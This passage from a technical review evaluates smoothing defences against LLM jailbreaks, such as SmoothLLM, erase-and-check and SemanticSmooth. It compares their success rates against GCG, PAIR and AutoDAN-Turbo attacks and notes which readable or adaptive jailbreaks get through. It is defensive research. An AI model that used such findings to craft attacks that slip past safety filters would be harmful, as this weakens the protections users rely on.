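Some of the headline results are probably too favourable, because Robey and colleagues tried many values of N and q for them and plotted the best combination. PAIR's success on GPT-3.5 fell by a factor of 29 with the best combination, but by a factor of about six at the fixed setting above.

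The judge can cause an error in the other direction by counting harmless replies as jailbreaks. In the GCG tests, it counted any answer without a listed refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", as a successful attack. Heavily edited prompts often led the model to reply that the question was a series of unrelated words and symbols. Robey and colleagues use such replies to explain why, with four copies or fewer, editing 20% of the characters sometimes gave a higher attack success rate than editing less.

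### Tests from 2026

Lin and colleagues repeated the test on a slightly different set of models and added AutoDAN-Turbo, the other readable attack in their comparison. Each cell gives the percentage success rate without SmoothLLM, then with it.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 95.2 → 8.6 | 98 → 52 | 80 → 52 |
| Llama-2-7B | 49.4 → 0.8 | 12 → 6 | 31 → 24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.4 → 12.0 | 32 → 24 | 60 → 53 |
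| GPT-3.5-turbo | not tested | 56 → 34 | 64 → 56 |

The results for Llama 2 match the original ones. On Qwen2.5, the newest model in the table, SmoothLLM stopped less than two fifths of the GCG attacks that had succeeded. Breaking the suffix doesn't help if Qwen2.5 would have answered the request without it. This may explain some of the remaining successes, but it is probably not the main reason, because the same attacks mostly failed when Lin and colleagues rewrote the edited copies as clean prose. Lin and colleagues argue that a model may behave unpredictably on garbled text because it saw nothing like it in training. The judge may also have counted confused replies as successes.

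The PAIR figure for Vicuna is also uncertain. It is 52% here but between 72% and 78% in Lin and colleagues' separate comparison of character edits. They do not explain the difference, and they give the edit rate only for the second test.

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested SmoothLLM only against readable jailbreaks. They collected 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources, including role-plays, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios, and ran them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. SmoothLLM made ten copies of each prompt and swapped 10% of the characters in each copy.

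| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 49% |
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 4% |
| Gemma 4 31B, OLMo 3.1 32B, Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 0% |
| Average of the six models | 13.3% | 15.2% |

The average rose slightly, and the improvement on Granite could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.32). Pratap and colleagues highlight the rise on Phi-4 (p ≈ 0.03). They suggest that random characters leave the request intact but disturb the wording the model learned to refuse, causing a borderline model to answer.

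Voting alone can't account for that rise. A vote of ten can multiply any prompt's success rate by at most about 1.23, which would take Phi-4 from 24% to about 30%. So either the edits made the model more compliant, as Pratap and colleagues believe, or the two runs differed for some other reason.

Another result in the study points to the second possibility. Erase-and-check, a defence described below, can only reject prompts, so it should never make an attack more successful. Yet when Pratap and colleagues applied it to DeepSeek-R1, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 11%. If runs can differ that much for reasons unrelated to the defence, a 14-point rise in one model out of six is weak evidence that SmoothLLM makes attacks more successful. There is stronger evidence that it gives little protection against readable jailbreaks, since Lin and colleagues also found that it had only a small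 effect against AutoDAN-Turbo on three of their four models.

### The k-unstable guarantee

Robey and colleagues also derived a guarantee that holds if the attack's suffix is k-unstable, meaning that the jailbreak fails exactly when at least k of the suffix's characters have changed. The per-copy block rate α is then the chance that the edits change at least k characters of the suffix.

Take a prompt of m characters, of which the last s are the suffix, and let M be the number of characters that SmoothLLM swaps. The chance that exactly i of the swaps fall in the suffix is

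C(s, i) · C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M)

and adding this up for i from k upwards gives α. (A swap has a 1% chance of drawing the same character again, which lowers α slightly.) Robey and colleagues print C(M, i) in place of C(s, i), which must be a slip. For the prompt below, their version of the terms would add up to about 0.00002 instead of 1. Kumarappan and Mehrotra use the correct form.

The GCG prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, about 96 of them in the suffix. At q = 10%, SmoothLLM swaps 16 characters in each copy of the prompt, an average of about nine of them in the suffix. If at least eight suffix characters must change to break the attack (k = 8), a single copy breaks it with probability α ≈ 0.8, and a majority vote over ten copies blocks it about 99% of the time. At q = 5%, SmoothLLM swaps only eight characters, and the chance that all eight land in the suffix is about 1%,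 so the guaranteed protection falls almost to zero.

In practice, an edit rate of 5% halved GCG's success, so many suffixes must break after fewer than eight changes. The guarantee is therefore very sensitive to k, which nobody knows for a new attack. A readable jailbreak may have no suitable k, because it has no separate suffix and its meaning can survive many typos.

SmoothLLM's random edits also affect any fixed instructions a developer has put in the prompt. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) proposes a guarantee based on randomly deleting parts of the user's query while leaving the developer's instructions and the chat format intact.

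### Allowing for attacks that survive

The k-unstable condition requires success to drop to zero after k changes, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra found that it declines gradually and levels off above zero. They therefore call a suffix (k, ε)-unstable if, after at least k changes, the jailbreak still succeeds with probability at most ε. This gives

α ≥ (1 − ε) · (chance that at least k edits fall in the suffix)

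With ε = 0, this is essentially the original condition.

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, a company wants to block GCG attacks on Llama 2 with 95% probability and sets ε at 0.05. The fitted curve falls below 5% after 5.5 changes, so k is 6. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix and q = 10%, SmoothLLM swaps 24 characters. The probability that at least six of these fall in the suffix is 0.978, so α is at least 0.95 × 0.978, or 0.93. They recommend ten copies, but by the binomial formula two would block more than 99% of attacks.

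That calculation uses the same ε for every attack, although the fitted curve is an average over many prompts. An average success rate of 5% could mean that one attack in 20 survives almost any edits. Extra copies would not stop that attack, so overall protection would stay near 95% however many the company used. Testing each attack prompt repeatedly would show how much success rates vary between prompts.

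The curve also limits how small an ε the company can choose. It levels off at 1.3% for swap edits on Llama 2, so no value of k satisfies ε = 0.01. For patch edits, the fitted floor is 4.3%, perhaps because a block of neighbouring edits can miss the suffix. Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested only two models with 7 billion parameters and note that anyone using the method must refit the curve for each model and attack.

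### A bound for any smoothing method

The guarantee that Lin and colleagues derived doesn't depend on the kind of edit. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent results is likely to fall below its expected value. If δ is the permitted chance that the vote fails, it is enough that

α ≥ 1/2 + √( ln(1/δ) / (2N) )

For ten copies and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.5 + √(2.996/20), or about 0.89. The exact binomial formula is just as easy to compute and shows that a block rate of about 0.70 is sufficient. Lin and colleagues' bound is valid but far from tight for ten copies, although they call it tight. A defence with α = 0.75 fails their condition and still blocks 98% of attacks.

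Neither formula shows whether α is high enough for a particular attack. Lin and colleagues assume that α grows at least in proportion to the edit rate q, with slope L. They call L a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant only limits how fast a function can change and doesn't ensure that it changes at all. Against a readable jailbreak, α may barely rise with the edit rate, which would make the guarantee useless.

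### Erase-and-check

Erase-and-check offers a guarantee without assuming anything about how fragile an attack is. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes the method, which systematically deletes text from a prompt and passes each shortened version to a safety filter, a separate model that classifies requests as harmful or safe.

In its simplest form, the method runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to a limit of d tokens. It rejects the prompt if the filter classifies any of these versions as harmful. One of Kumar and colleagues' examples is a harmful request followed by the six tokens "hilt thou ordinary the our tly". Removing six tokens leaves the bare request. If the filter classifies that request as harmful, the method rejects the attack, regardless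 of how the filter classifies the other versions.

The same argument covers every suffix of up to d tokens, so the detection rate under such an attack is at least the filter's detection rate on the bare requests, which is easy to measure. That rate was 92% on 520 harmful requests with Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 requests with DistilBERT, a small model that Kumar and colleagues trained as a filter. At d = 20, the Llama 2 version let through 97% of safe prompts.

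A majority vote over the shortened versions would give a much weaker guarantee. Kumar and colleagues prove that it could cover a suffix only if the suffix has at most d/2 tokens and fewer tokens than the number of versions of the bare request that the filter classifies as harmful. That number can be small, because a harmful request often looks harmless without its last few words. Rejecting a prompt on a single detection works because attackers only try to make harmful prompts pass as safe. Nobody gains from making a safe prompt look harmful, so the method needs no guarantee against that.

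The guarantee takes a lot of computation when the added text can be anywhere. If the attacker inserts one block of up to d tokens, the method must try every starting point and length, which gives roughly n · d versions for a prompt of n tokens. If the attacker can scatter single tokens through the prompt, the method must try every combination of up to d deletions. With DistilBERT, this took 0.32 seconds per prompt for two tokens and 28 seconds for six.

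Kumar and colleagues also tested faster versions that lack the guarantee against a form of GCG that targets the DistilBERT filter itself. Without any deletions, a 20-token suffix made the filter classify every harmful prompt as safe. Checking a random 30% of the shortened versions restored detection to more than 90%. A sample of that size would usually miss the one version that removes exactly the suffix, so removing part of it must often have been enough. Another method repeatedly deleted the token whose removal gave the prompt the highest harmfulness score, and it detected 94% of harmful prompts after nine rounds.

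The guarantee covers text added to an otherwise unchanged request. It doesn't cover a harmful request rewritten as a story, because deleting tokens may never produce a version that the filter detects as harmful. But the filter can still detect harmful content in the full prompt. In Lin and colleagues' tests, erase-and-check reduced PAIR's success from 98% to 6% on Vicuna and from 32% to 6% on Qwen2.5, far below the rates with SmoothLLM. AutoDAN-Turbo still succeeded 37% and 34% of the time on those models. Erase-and-check also lowered accuracy on ordinary prompts considerably.

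Pratap and colleagues found almost no benefit from erase-and-check. The average attack success rate was 13.2% with it and 13.3% without a defence, and it was the same whether they deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. They conclude that readable attacks have no harmful core that deletion could expose. This is plausible for role-plays, but their count of missed attacks includes prompts for which every shortened version was unsafe. If the filter labelled those versions unsafe, the original method would have rejected the prompts immediately. The test may therefore not have followed the published rule, and Lin and colleagues' results are better evidence of how the method performs on readable attacks.

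## Repairing or paraphrasing the copies before the vote

SmoothLLM's garbled text can confuse a model whether the prompt is hostile or harmless. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, counted how often Vicuna replied that it had trouble understanding the question. On GCG prompts, this happened 10% of the time when SmoothLLM edited 10% of the characters and 76% of the time when it edited 30%. On PAIR's readable prompts, which are closer to what ordinary users write, the rates were 4% and 24%.

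A confused reply blocks an attack as well as a refusal does, but it doesn't help a user with a harmless question. Three methods therefore turn each perturbed copy back into ordinary prose before the model answers it. But a repair good enough to restore a harmless request may also restore a jailbreak.

### Masking words and filling them in

Self-denoised smoothing, the method that Ji and Hou's group proposed, works as follows.

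1. Make several copies of the prompt and replace a random share of the words in each with a mask symbol.
2. Ask the model to fill the gaps so that the text is fluent and keeps its meaning.
3. Run the model on each completed copy and take a majority vote.

This method first masks some words, to try to hide those the attacker chose, and the model then fills the masks with more ordinary words. When the mask rate is above about 60%, too little text remains for the model to guess the missing words, so the method deletes the masks instead. By contrast, the self-denoising that Agrawal and colleagues tested repairs damage that is already in the text.

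Ji and colleagues first tested the defence on classification with Alpaca, an early open model. Two similar attacks, DeepWordBug and TextBugger, searched for changes to the samples that would fool the defended classifier itself. The table gives accuracy under attack, in per cent, on film reviews (SST-2) and news topics (AG News).

| Method | SST-2, DeepWordBug | SST-2, TextBugger | AG News, DeepWordBug | AG News, TextBugger |
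|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 52.0 | 45.0 | 58.5 | 50.5 |
| Masks left in the text | 52.5 | 48.0 | 58.0 | 53.0 |
| Masks filled in | 64.5 | 55.5 | 70.0 | 66.0 |

Masking alone did very little, so nearly all of the gain came from filling the gaps. Yet the method masked only 5% of the words, about one in a 20-word review, so most of the attacker's changes must have stayed visible. A likely explanation is that the model also corrected misspellings elsewhere in the sentence, since it was asked for natural and coherent text. If so, the method works here for the same reason as plain self-denoising. The study does not test repair without masking, which would settle this.

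Masking also provides a guarantee for classification. Suppose an attacker replaces one word of a 20-word review and each copy masks 14 words. The replaced word is visible in 30% of the copies, so it can change at most 30% of the votes, and a label with more than 80% of the votes keeps its majority. Ji and colleagues found that, against an attacker who replaces up to 5% of the words, the share of samples for which the right answer provably survives was 11.5% higher on SST-2 and 26.3% higher on AG News than with the masks left in. But at that attack level they used mask rates of 70% and 80%, and at those rates the method deletes the masks. The gains therefore come from removing the mask symbols, not from the model's repairs.

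The jailbreak tests used Vicuna-13B, ten copies and 50 harmful requests, with attack prompts that had already worked on the undefended model. A defence counted as successful only if the model recognised the request as harmful and refused, so a confused reply counted as a failure. By that standard, at a rate of 30%, self-denoised smoothing stopped 100% of GCG prompts and 86% of PAIR prompts, while SmoothLLM stopped 24% and 54%.

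Most of this gap disappears if confused replies count as blocked, as they do in an ordinary attack success rate. All the GCG prompts then fail under both methods. PAIR succeeds 22% of the time against SmoothLLM and 14% against self-denoised smoothing, and also 14% when the masks are left in. Filling in the masks mainly stopped the model from being confused. That is useful for harmless prompts, but it is only weak evidence of better protection.

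### Seven rewrites and a policy for choosing among them

SemanticSmooth makes no random edits at all. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, have the model rewrite each of ten copies in one of seven ways:

- correct the spelling and grammar
- put the verbs in the past tense
- replace verbs and nouns with synonyms
- translate the text into French
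- summarise it
- paraphrase it
- lay it out in Markdown, a simple formatting language

The model then answers every copy and a vote decides the outcome, as in SmoothLLM.

The best rewrite depends on the prompt. Correcting the spelling changes most of a gibberish suffix but hardly touches a PAIR prompt, which rarely contains a spelling mistake. A summary may drop the fictional story around a harmful request, but it can also drop details from a harmless one. Ji and colleagues therefore trained a small network, the policy, which reads the prompt and assigns a probability to each rewrite. Training maximises

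E[ −J(F(T(x′))) ] + E[ C(F(T(x))) ]

Here x′ is a hostile prompt, x is a harmless one, T is a rewrite drawn from the policy and F is the model. J is 1 if the answer gives the forbidden content and −1 if the model refuses. C is 1 if the answer to a harmless prompt is correct and −1 if it isn't. Suppose that for some hostile prompt a summary leads to a refusal 80% of the time and a spelling correction does so 50% of the time. The expected reward is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for the summary and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the spelling correction, so training shifts probability towards the summary. To save computation, training scores one rewrite at a time and ignores the vote.

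The training data were 50 GCG prompts, 50 PAIR prompts and 50 harmless instructions. The policy learned to select summaries and reformatting more often for hostile prompts, and spelling correction and rewriting in the past tense more often for harmless ones. The pattern was similar on two sets of prompts that were not in the training data, harmless instructions from another benchmark and jailbreaks from AutoDAN, which automatically refines hand-written jailbreaks.

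The table gives attack success rates on Vicuna-13B, in per cent, for attacks prepared against the undefended model.

| Defence | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| SmoothLLM, swapped characters | 0 | 46 | 56 |
| Spelling correction only | 14 | 52 | 50 |
| Paraphrase only | 12 | 40 | 52 |
| Summary only | 4 | 28 | 28 |
| Rewrites chosen at random | 8 | 44 | 44 |
| Rewrites chosen by the policy | 2 | 20 | 26 |

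The test used 50 harmful requests, so one request equals two percentage points. The policy did better than summaries alone by four requests on PAIR and by one on each of the other attacks. Most of the protection therefore comes from summarising, and the policy is mainly useful for avoiding summarising harmless prompts. On Llama 2, SemanticSmooth with the policy reduced PAIR's success rate from 86% to 24% and stopped the other two attacks completely. On GPT-3.5, it reduced PAIR's success rate from 92% to 28% and AutoDAN's from 58% to zero.

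A baseline of exactly 100% for three attacks suggests that the Vicuna prompts were chosen because they had worked. Some may have worked by luck and would have failed on a second attempt even without a defence. The fall from 100% therefore probably overstates the protection somewhat.

The policy must also tell hostile prompts from harmless ones so that it summarises only the hostile ones, which makes it partly a jailbreak detector. If it misclassifies a jailbreak as harmless, it will probably correct the spelling instead, and spelling correction alone let about half of the readable attacks through.

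### What paraphrases revealed about gibberish suffixes

When Vicuna paraphrased GCG prompts, it often turned the gibberish suffix into a readable request about how to answer. Ji and colleagues sorted 100 of these paraphrases by hand. Of these, 25 turned the suffix into a request for a certain output format, 23 into a request for code, 17 into a change of tone, 10 into a role-play and 8 into a change of language. In the other 17, the suffix had mostly disappeared.

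To test whether these readings were invented, they showed people paraphrases of two prompts with the same harmful request but different suffixes, along with the model's reply to one of the original prompts. People matched the reply to the right paraphrase 74% of the time, against 50% by chance, so the suffixes seem to carry some meaning for the model. But the paraphrases, most of which kept that meaning, succeeded as attacks only 12% of the time. This is further evidence that GCG's effect depends largely on the exact string.

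### Random edits followed by a rewrite

Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing, which Lin and colleagues published in 2026, combines SmoothLLM's random edits with SemanticSmooth's rewrites.

1. Edit a random share of the characters or words in each copy.
2. Rewrite each copy in one of the seven ways, chosen at random or by a trained policy.
3. Run the model on every copy and take a majority vote.
4. If most copies received an answer, answer the original prompt. Otherwise, return one of the refusals.

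Because of the last step, a harmless prompt that passes the vote gets an answer to its original wording. SemanticSmooth instead returns an answer to one of the rewrites, which may have lost a detail.

Lin and colleagues took the idea from image classification, where an earlier defence removes the noise from each noisy copy before classifying it. They argue that the rewrite doesn't just undo the random edits, which affect only a few words, because it rephrases the whole prompt and so produces a different one from the original.

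These are the attack success rates, in per cent, on Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

| Defence | Vicuna: GCG | Vicuna: PAIR | Vicuna: AutoDAN-Turbo | Qwen2.5: GCG | Qwen2.5: PAIR | Qwen2.5: AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2 | 98 | 80 | 19.4 | 32 | 60 |
| SemanticSmooth, random choice | 7.4 | 42 | 56 | 7.4 | 26 | 52 |
| SemanticSmooth, policy | 2.2 | 22 | 44 | 2.4 | 14 | 46 |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify, random choice | 3.4 | 36 | 51 | 3.1 | 20 | 52 |
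| Disrupt-and-Rectify, policy | 0 | 20 | 38 | 1.0 | 10 | 38 |

A different group tested SemanticSmooth against GCG and PAIR on a smaller version of Vicuna and got almost the same results as the original ones. AutoDAN-Turbo is much harder to stop. Even with the best defence in the table, nearly half of its successful attacks on Vicuna and almost two thirds of those on Qwen2.5 still succeed.

To measure what the rewriting adds, Lin and colleagues removed it and kept the random edits. GCG's success rate rose from 0% to 7.2% on Vicuna, from 0% to 0.5% on Llama 2 and from 1.0% to 10.3% on Qwen2.5. This is good evidence that the rewriting matters, especially on Qwen2.5, where random edits alone stopped fewer than half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Lin and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with PAIR or AutoDAN-Turbo.

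Removing the random edits instead of the rewrites amounts to using SemanticSmooth. The fairer comparison is between the rows that choose a rewrite at random, because the trained policies may differ. In those rows, the random edits lowered GCG's success by about 4 points and PAIR's by 6 on both models. They lowered AutoDAN-Turbo's by 5 points on Vicuna and not at all on Qwen2.5. The rewriting therefore accounts for most of the reduction in attack success, and the random edits add a modest amount.

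The theoretical explanation for the improvement is less convincing. Lin and colleagues suppose that an attack on a prompt of M characters fails after k changes and that the rewrite makes Δ of them. Random edits must then make only k − Δ, so the necessary edit rate falls from k/M to (k − Δ)/M. With M = 160, k = 8 and Δ = 4, it would fall from 5% to 2.5%. But a rewrite that corrects a random typo reverses a change instead of adding one, so Δ could be negative. The explanation also fits poorly with their own plot of some prompts by meaning before and after the treatment, in which the prompts moved less when the defence succeeded than when it failed.

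Ten copies took 7.7 seconds to process, compared with 0.7 for one copy and 1.6 for two. On Llama 2, two copies protected against GCG almost as well as ten, with attack success rates of 1% or less for every kind of edit. This may not hold for readable attacks, which Lin and colleagues did not include in the two-copy test.

### Noise inside the model

RESTA, described in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025), avoids odd-looking text by leaving the words alone and adding random noise to their embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. Ten noisy copies vote on each of the first 20 tokens of the reply, and the model then continues normally from the original prompt. Twenty tokens are usually enough because a reply that begins with a refusal tends to continue as one. On Vicuna-13B, the strongest setting reported for each attack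 cut GCG's success rate from 94% to 2%, PAIR's from 84% to 30% and that of a random-search attack from 96% to 44%. With SmoothLLM, the rates were 7%, 66% and 68%. RESTA needs access to the model's internals, so a customer who can only send prompts to a closed model can't use it.

### Attacks aimed at the defended model

Apart from the classification test, all of these results come from attacks prepared without taking the defence into account. Robey and colleagues also tested SmoothLLM against an adaptive version of GCG. GCG normally uses the model's gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the output, but SmoothLLM's random character edits and vote provide no gradients. They therefore attacked a substitute for the defence that does have gradients. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the resulting attack was no stronger against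 SmoothLLM than ordinary GCG. This is limited evidence that the defence is strong, because the attack may have failed due to a poor substitute.

The later papers used attacks that need no gradients. The table shows success rates on Vicuna, in per cent. The last column refers to the method named in the first column.

| Method proposed in the study | Attack | No defence | SmoothLLM | Proposed method |
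|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-denoised smoothing | PAIR | 72 | 46 | 32 |
| SemanticSmooth, policy | PAIR | 76 | 48 | 34 |
| SemanticSmooth, policy | AutoDAN | 90 | 56 | 42 |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify, policy | PAIR | 98 | 60 | 22 |

In the first row, confused replies again count as blocked, and a mask rate of 30% is compared with SmoothLLM's usual edit rate of 10%. When SmoothLLM also edited 30% of the characters, PAIR's success fell to the same 32%, so the row isn't evidence that filling in masks stops more adaptive attacks than SmoothLLM does.

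SemanticSmooth was much less effective against adaptive attacks. It had stopped 80% of the prepared PAIR prompts and 74% of the prepared AutoDAN prompts, but it reduced the success of the adaptive versions by only 55% and 53%. Part of the difference may come from how the prepared prompts were chosen. SemanticSmooth also lowered adaptive PAIR's success rate on other models, from 16% to 2% on Llama 2 and from 52% to 20% on GPT-3.5.

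Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing was more robust. When Lin and colleagues let PAIR adapt to it, PAIR's success rate rose from 20% to 22% on Vicuna, from 10% to 12% on Qwen2.5 and from 12% to 16% on GPT-3.5. In the same test, PAIR succeeded 28% of the time on Vicuna and 16% on Qwen2.5 against SemanticSmooth with its policy, and 60% and 28% against SmoothLLM. Erase-and-check was the strongest of the four defences, with success rates of 12% and 6%.

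These tests are adaptive only in a limited sense. PAIR responds to the defended model's replies but uses no knowledge of how the defence works, and in the self-denoised smoothing study it had only 20 attempts per request. An attacker who knew about the rewrites could look for wording that survives a summary or that the policy treats as harmless, but none of the studies tried this. Lin and colleagues did not adapt AutoDAN-Turbo either, although it was the more successful attack in their main test and needs no access to the model's internals. Hase and colleagues tested RESTA only on existing attack prompts.

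Another untested risk is that the hostile prompt could influence the model doing the rewriting, which also reads it. Hase and colleagues point out that a defence that relies on an additional model has to protect that model as well. Such influence could affect every copy at once, and a vote offers little protection against a fault they all share.

### Later independent tests

The papers that introduced these rewriting methods tested no model newer than Qwen2.5-7B. Pratap and colleagues tested two of the methods on six newer open models, using the same readable jailbreaks they used against SmoothLLM. Four of the models had refused every prompt without a defence, and attack success rates on them stayed at or near zero with the methods applied, so only the other two could show much benefit.

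| Model | No defence | Self-denoised smoothing | SemanticSmooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 28% | 62.5% |
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 36% | 32% |
| Average of all six models | 13.3% | 10.7% | 16.0% |

The halving on Granite is too large to be chance (p < 0.001), but the rise on Phi-4 could be chance (p ≈ 0.06). Neither rise under SemanticSmooth is statistically significant given the number of prompts tested. These results suggest that SemanticSmooth did not help and that self-denoised smoothing helped one model. About 7% of the self-denoised runs ended in errors, which adds some uncertainty.

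Pratap and colleagues argue that filling in masks must fail against a role-play, because the 70% of words still visible largely determine the missing 30%, so the model rebuilds the attack. The original method supports this, since the model is instructed to keep the meaning, tone and style. But the argument doesn't explain the large improvement on Granite, and Ji and colleagues found that heavier masking stopped more of the prepared PAIR prompts. Pratap and colleagues have a stronger case against SemanticSmooth. If the harmful content is the meaning of the prompt, the attack survives any rewrite that keeps that meaning. In their test, the copies of a prompt also tended to succeed or fail together, and when that happens, extra copies add little.

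The test used seven rewritten copies per prompt, apparently without the trained policy, so it is closest to SemanticSmooth with randomly chosen rewrites. In the original study, that version was much weaker than the one with the trained policy.

A rewrite can even help an attacker by putting a request in a form the model hasn't learned to refuse. One of SemanticSmooth's seven rewrites, the change to the past tense, is also a known jailbreak. *PandaGuard* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 49 models, found that this jailbreak succeeded 13% of the time on average, the third-highest rate among the attacks it compared. SemanticSmooth's policy tends to select this rewrite for prompts that look harmless. A vote should outweigh an occasional bad rewrite, but not one that the policy selects for many copies.

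Testing one attack at a time also makes a defence look stronger than it is. In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) disguised 100 harmful requests in eleven ways, including as code, formal logic and text inside an image, and sent them to Qwen2.5-VL, a model that accepts images. They counted a request as broken if any of its eleven versions succeeded. Without a defence, 89% of the requests were broken, compared with 81% under a version of SemanticSmooth that only summarises. Raising the number of copies from five to ten lowered the average success rate of a single attack from 23.5% to 22.0%, but the share of broken requests rose to 83%, an increase of only two requests that may be due to chance. The gap between 22% and 83% matters more, because a real attacker can try several methods. However, SemanticSmooth was designed for text, and six of the eleven disguises were images.

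There is less evidence on commercial models. *EvoDefense* tests six existing defences, including SmoothLLM and SemanticSmooth, on GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and four older open models. Its own method, in which a guard model writes protective instructions for the target model, did better than all six on every model. It reduced AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate on Gemini 3 Flash from 29.4% to 8.4%. Readable attacks therefore still worked on a fairly recent commercial model, but the ranking alone doesn't show how much SemanticSmooth would have helped. Other commercial models may leave few successful attacks to prevent, since Shen and colleagues found success rates below 3% for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 without any defence, although they counted only answers that the judge gave the maximum score.

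Nobody outside Lin's group seems to have tested Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing yet, so its lead over SemanticSmooth rests on its developers' own comparison.

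## What these defences cost on clean tasks

Most prompts that reach a deployed model contain no jailbreak or serious typo, so a defence mostly runs on text that doesn't need it. Agrawal and colleagues found that methods that repair instructions or vote over them lowered clean accuracy by at most one point. The loss from smoothing defences against jailbreaks varies far more, from almost nothing to about 30 points, which in one case was two thirds of the undefended score.

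### SmoothLLM on multiple-choice questions

Robey and colleagues tested SmoothLLM on PIQA, where the model must pick which of two ways of doing an everyday physical task would work. In the main text, they report that accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3% on Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% on Vicuna. Those figures are for patches, the mildest kind of edit, with 20 copies of each prompt. Accuracy fell further in other settings. The table gives accuracy in per cent with 5% of the characters edited.

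| Model | No defence | Patch, 20 copies | Patch, 10 copies | Swap, 10 copies | Swap, 2 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 76.7 | 70.3 | 67.0 | 62.1 | 55.1 |
| Vicuna | 77.4 | 71.9 | 68.7 | 66.1 | 58.8 |

Guessing would score 50%, so Llama 2 scores 26.7 points above chance without the defence. Using swap edits and ten copies cuts that margin by more than half, to 12.1 points.

Robey and colleagues also used OpenBookQA, a set of science questions with four options, and ToxiGen, in which the model judges whether a statement is toxic. They describe the defended and undefended scores on these two as particularly close. But neither model scored much above chance even without the defence. Llama 2 scored 33.8% on OpenBookQA, where guessing gives 25%, and swapping 5% of the characters lowered this to between 22.8% and 24.8%. On ToxiGen its undefended score was 51.6%, already close to the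 50% expected from guessing.

It is a little surprising that extra copies help SmoothLLM on clean tasks, because its vote decides only whether the replies look like jailbreaks. The method then picks one reply at random from the winning side, so it can return a wrong answer even when nine of ten copies produce the right one. Instruction ensembling votes on the labels themselves, so the nine correct answers would win. Extra copies probably help SmoothLLM because they let the vote filter out confused replies, which often begin "I'm sorry" and so look like refusals. Suppose each copy has a 10% chance of producing a confused reply. With two copies, a single confused reply makes a tie, which SmoothLLM treats as a block, so the user gets a confused reply 19% of the time. With ten copies, this happens about once in 600 prompts.

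### Scores on instruction following

Ji and colleagues (2024) and Lin and colleagues (2026) ran the smoothing defences on the benchmark of 541 harmless prompts with checkable requirements. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which the reply met the requirements.

| Defence | Vicuna-13B (2024) | Llama 2 (2024) | GPT-3.5 (2024) | Vicuna-7B (2026) | Llama 2 (2026) | Qwen2.5 (2026) | GPT-3.5 (2026) |
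|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 44.7 | 60.8 | 38.1 | 36.6 | 61.6 | 63.2 |
| SmoothLLM | 18.7 | 14.3 | 38.3 | 19.8 | 17.0 | 31.3 | 44.0 |
| Erase-and-check | 22.9 | 20.0 | 48.1 | 19.3 | 17.2 | 34.4 | 47.2 |
| SemanticSmooth, random choice | 30.7 | 21.9 | 48.4 | 25.2 | 21.3 | 42.5 | 52.2 |
| SemanticSmooth, policy | 44.2 | 31.1 | 58.7 | 35.4 | 30.9 | 56.2 | 58.7 |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify, random choice | – | – | – | 30.5 | 28.7 | 52.4 | 56.4 |
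| Disrupt-and-Rectify, policy | – | – | – | 36.7 | 33.6 | 58.0 | 61.2 |

In the 2024 study, SmoothLLM lost between 18 and 30 points on every model. Bias towards the study's own new defence is an unlikely explanation, because all four of SmoothLLM's inventors co-wrote the study. The study swapped 10% of the characters, twice the highest rate in the PIQA tests.

Among the defences that rewrite prompts, Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing with its trained policy lost the least, between 1.4 and 3.6 percentage points, or roughly 8 to 19 of the 541 prompts. The perplexity filter, which doesn't rewrite prompts, lost less than a point in the same test.

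It is uncertain how much SemanticSmooth lowers Llama 2's score on clean tasks. The two studies report nearly the same score with the defence (31.1% and 30.9%), but their scores without it differ by 8 points, so the loss is 13.6 points in one study and 5.7 in the other. Neither study explains this gap, though different settings or stricter scoring of replies could produce one of that size.

### How far a clean prompt is altered

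The most obvious cause of the accuracy loss is damage to the prompt. The edit rate applies to characters, so at 10% a five-letter word stays intact with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, and about four in ten such words contain an error. At 5%, nearly one in four does. When Zhu, Zhang and colleagues put a typo in only 10% of the words, GPT-5.4 without reasoning lost between 5 and 9 points, and the models in the table are much weaker.

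Patch edits change as many characters but concentrate the changes in two or three neighbouring words, so the rest of the prompt stays readable. Ji and colleagues found that Vicuna's score fell by 17.6 points with patches, 23.2 with insertions and 28.1 with swaps.

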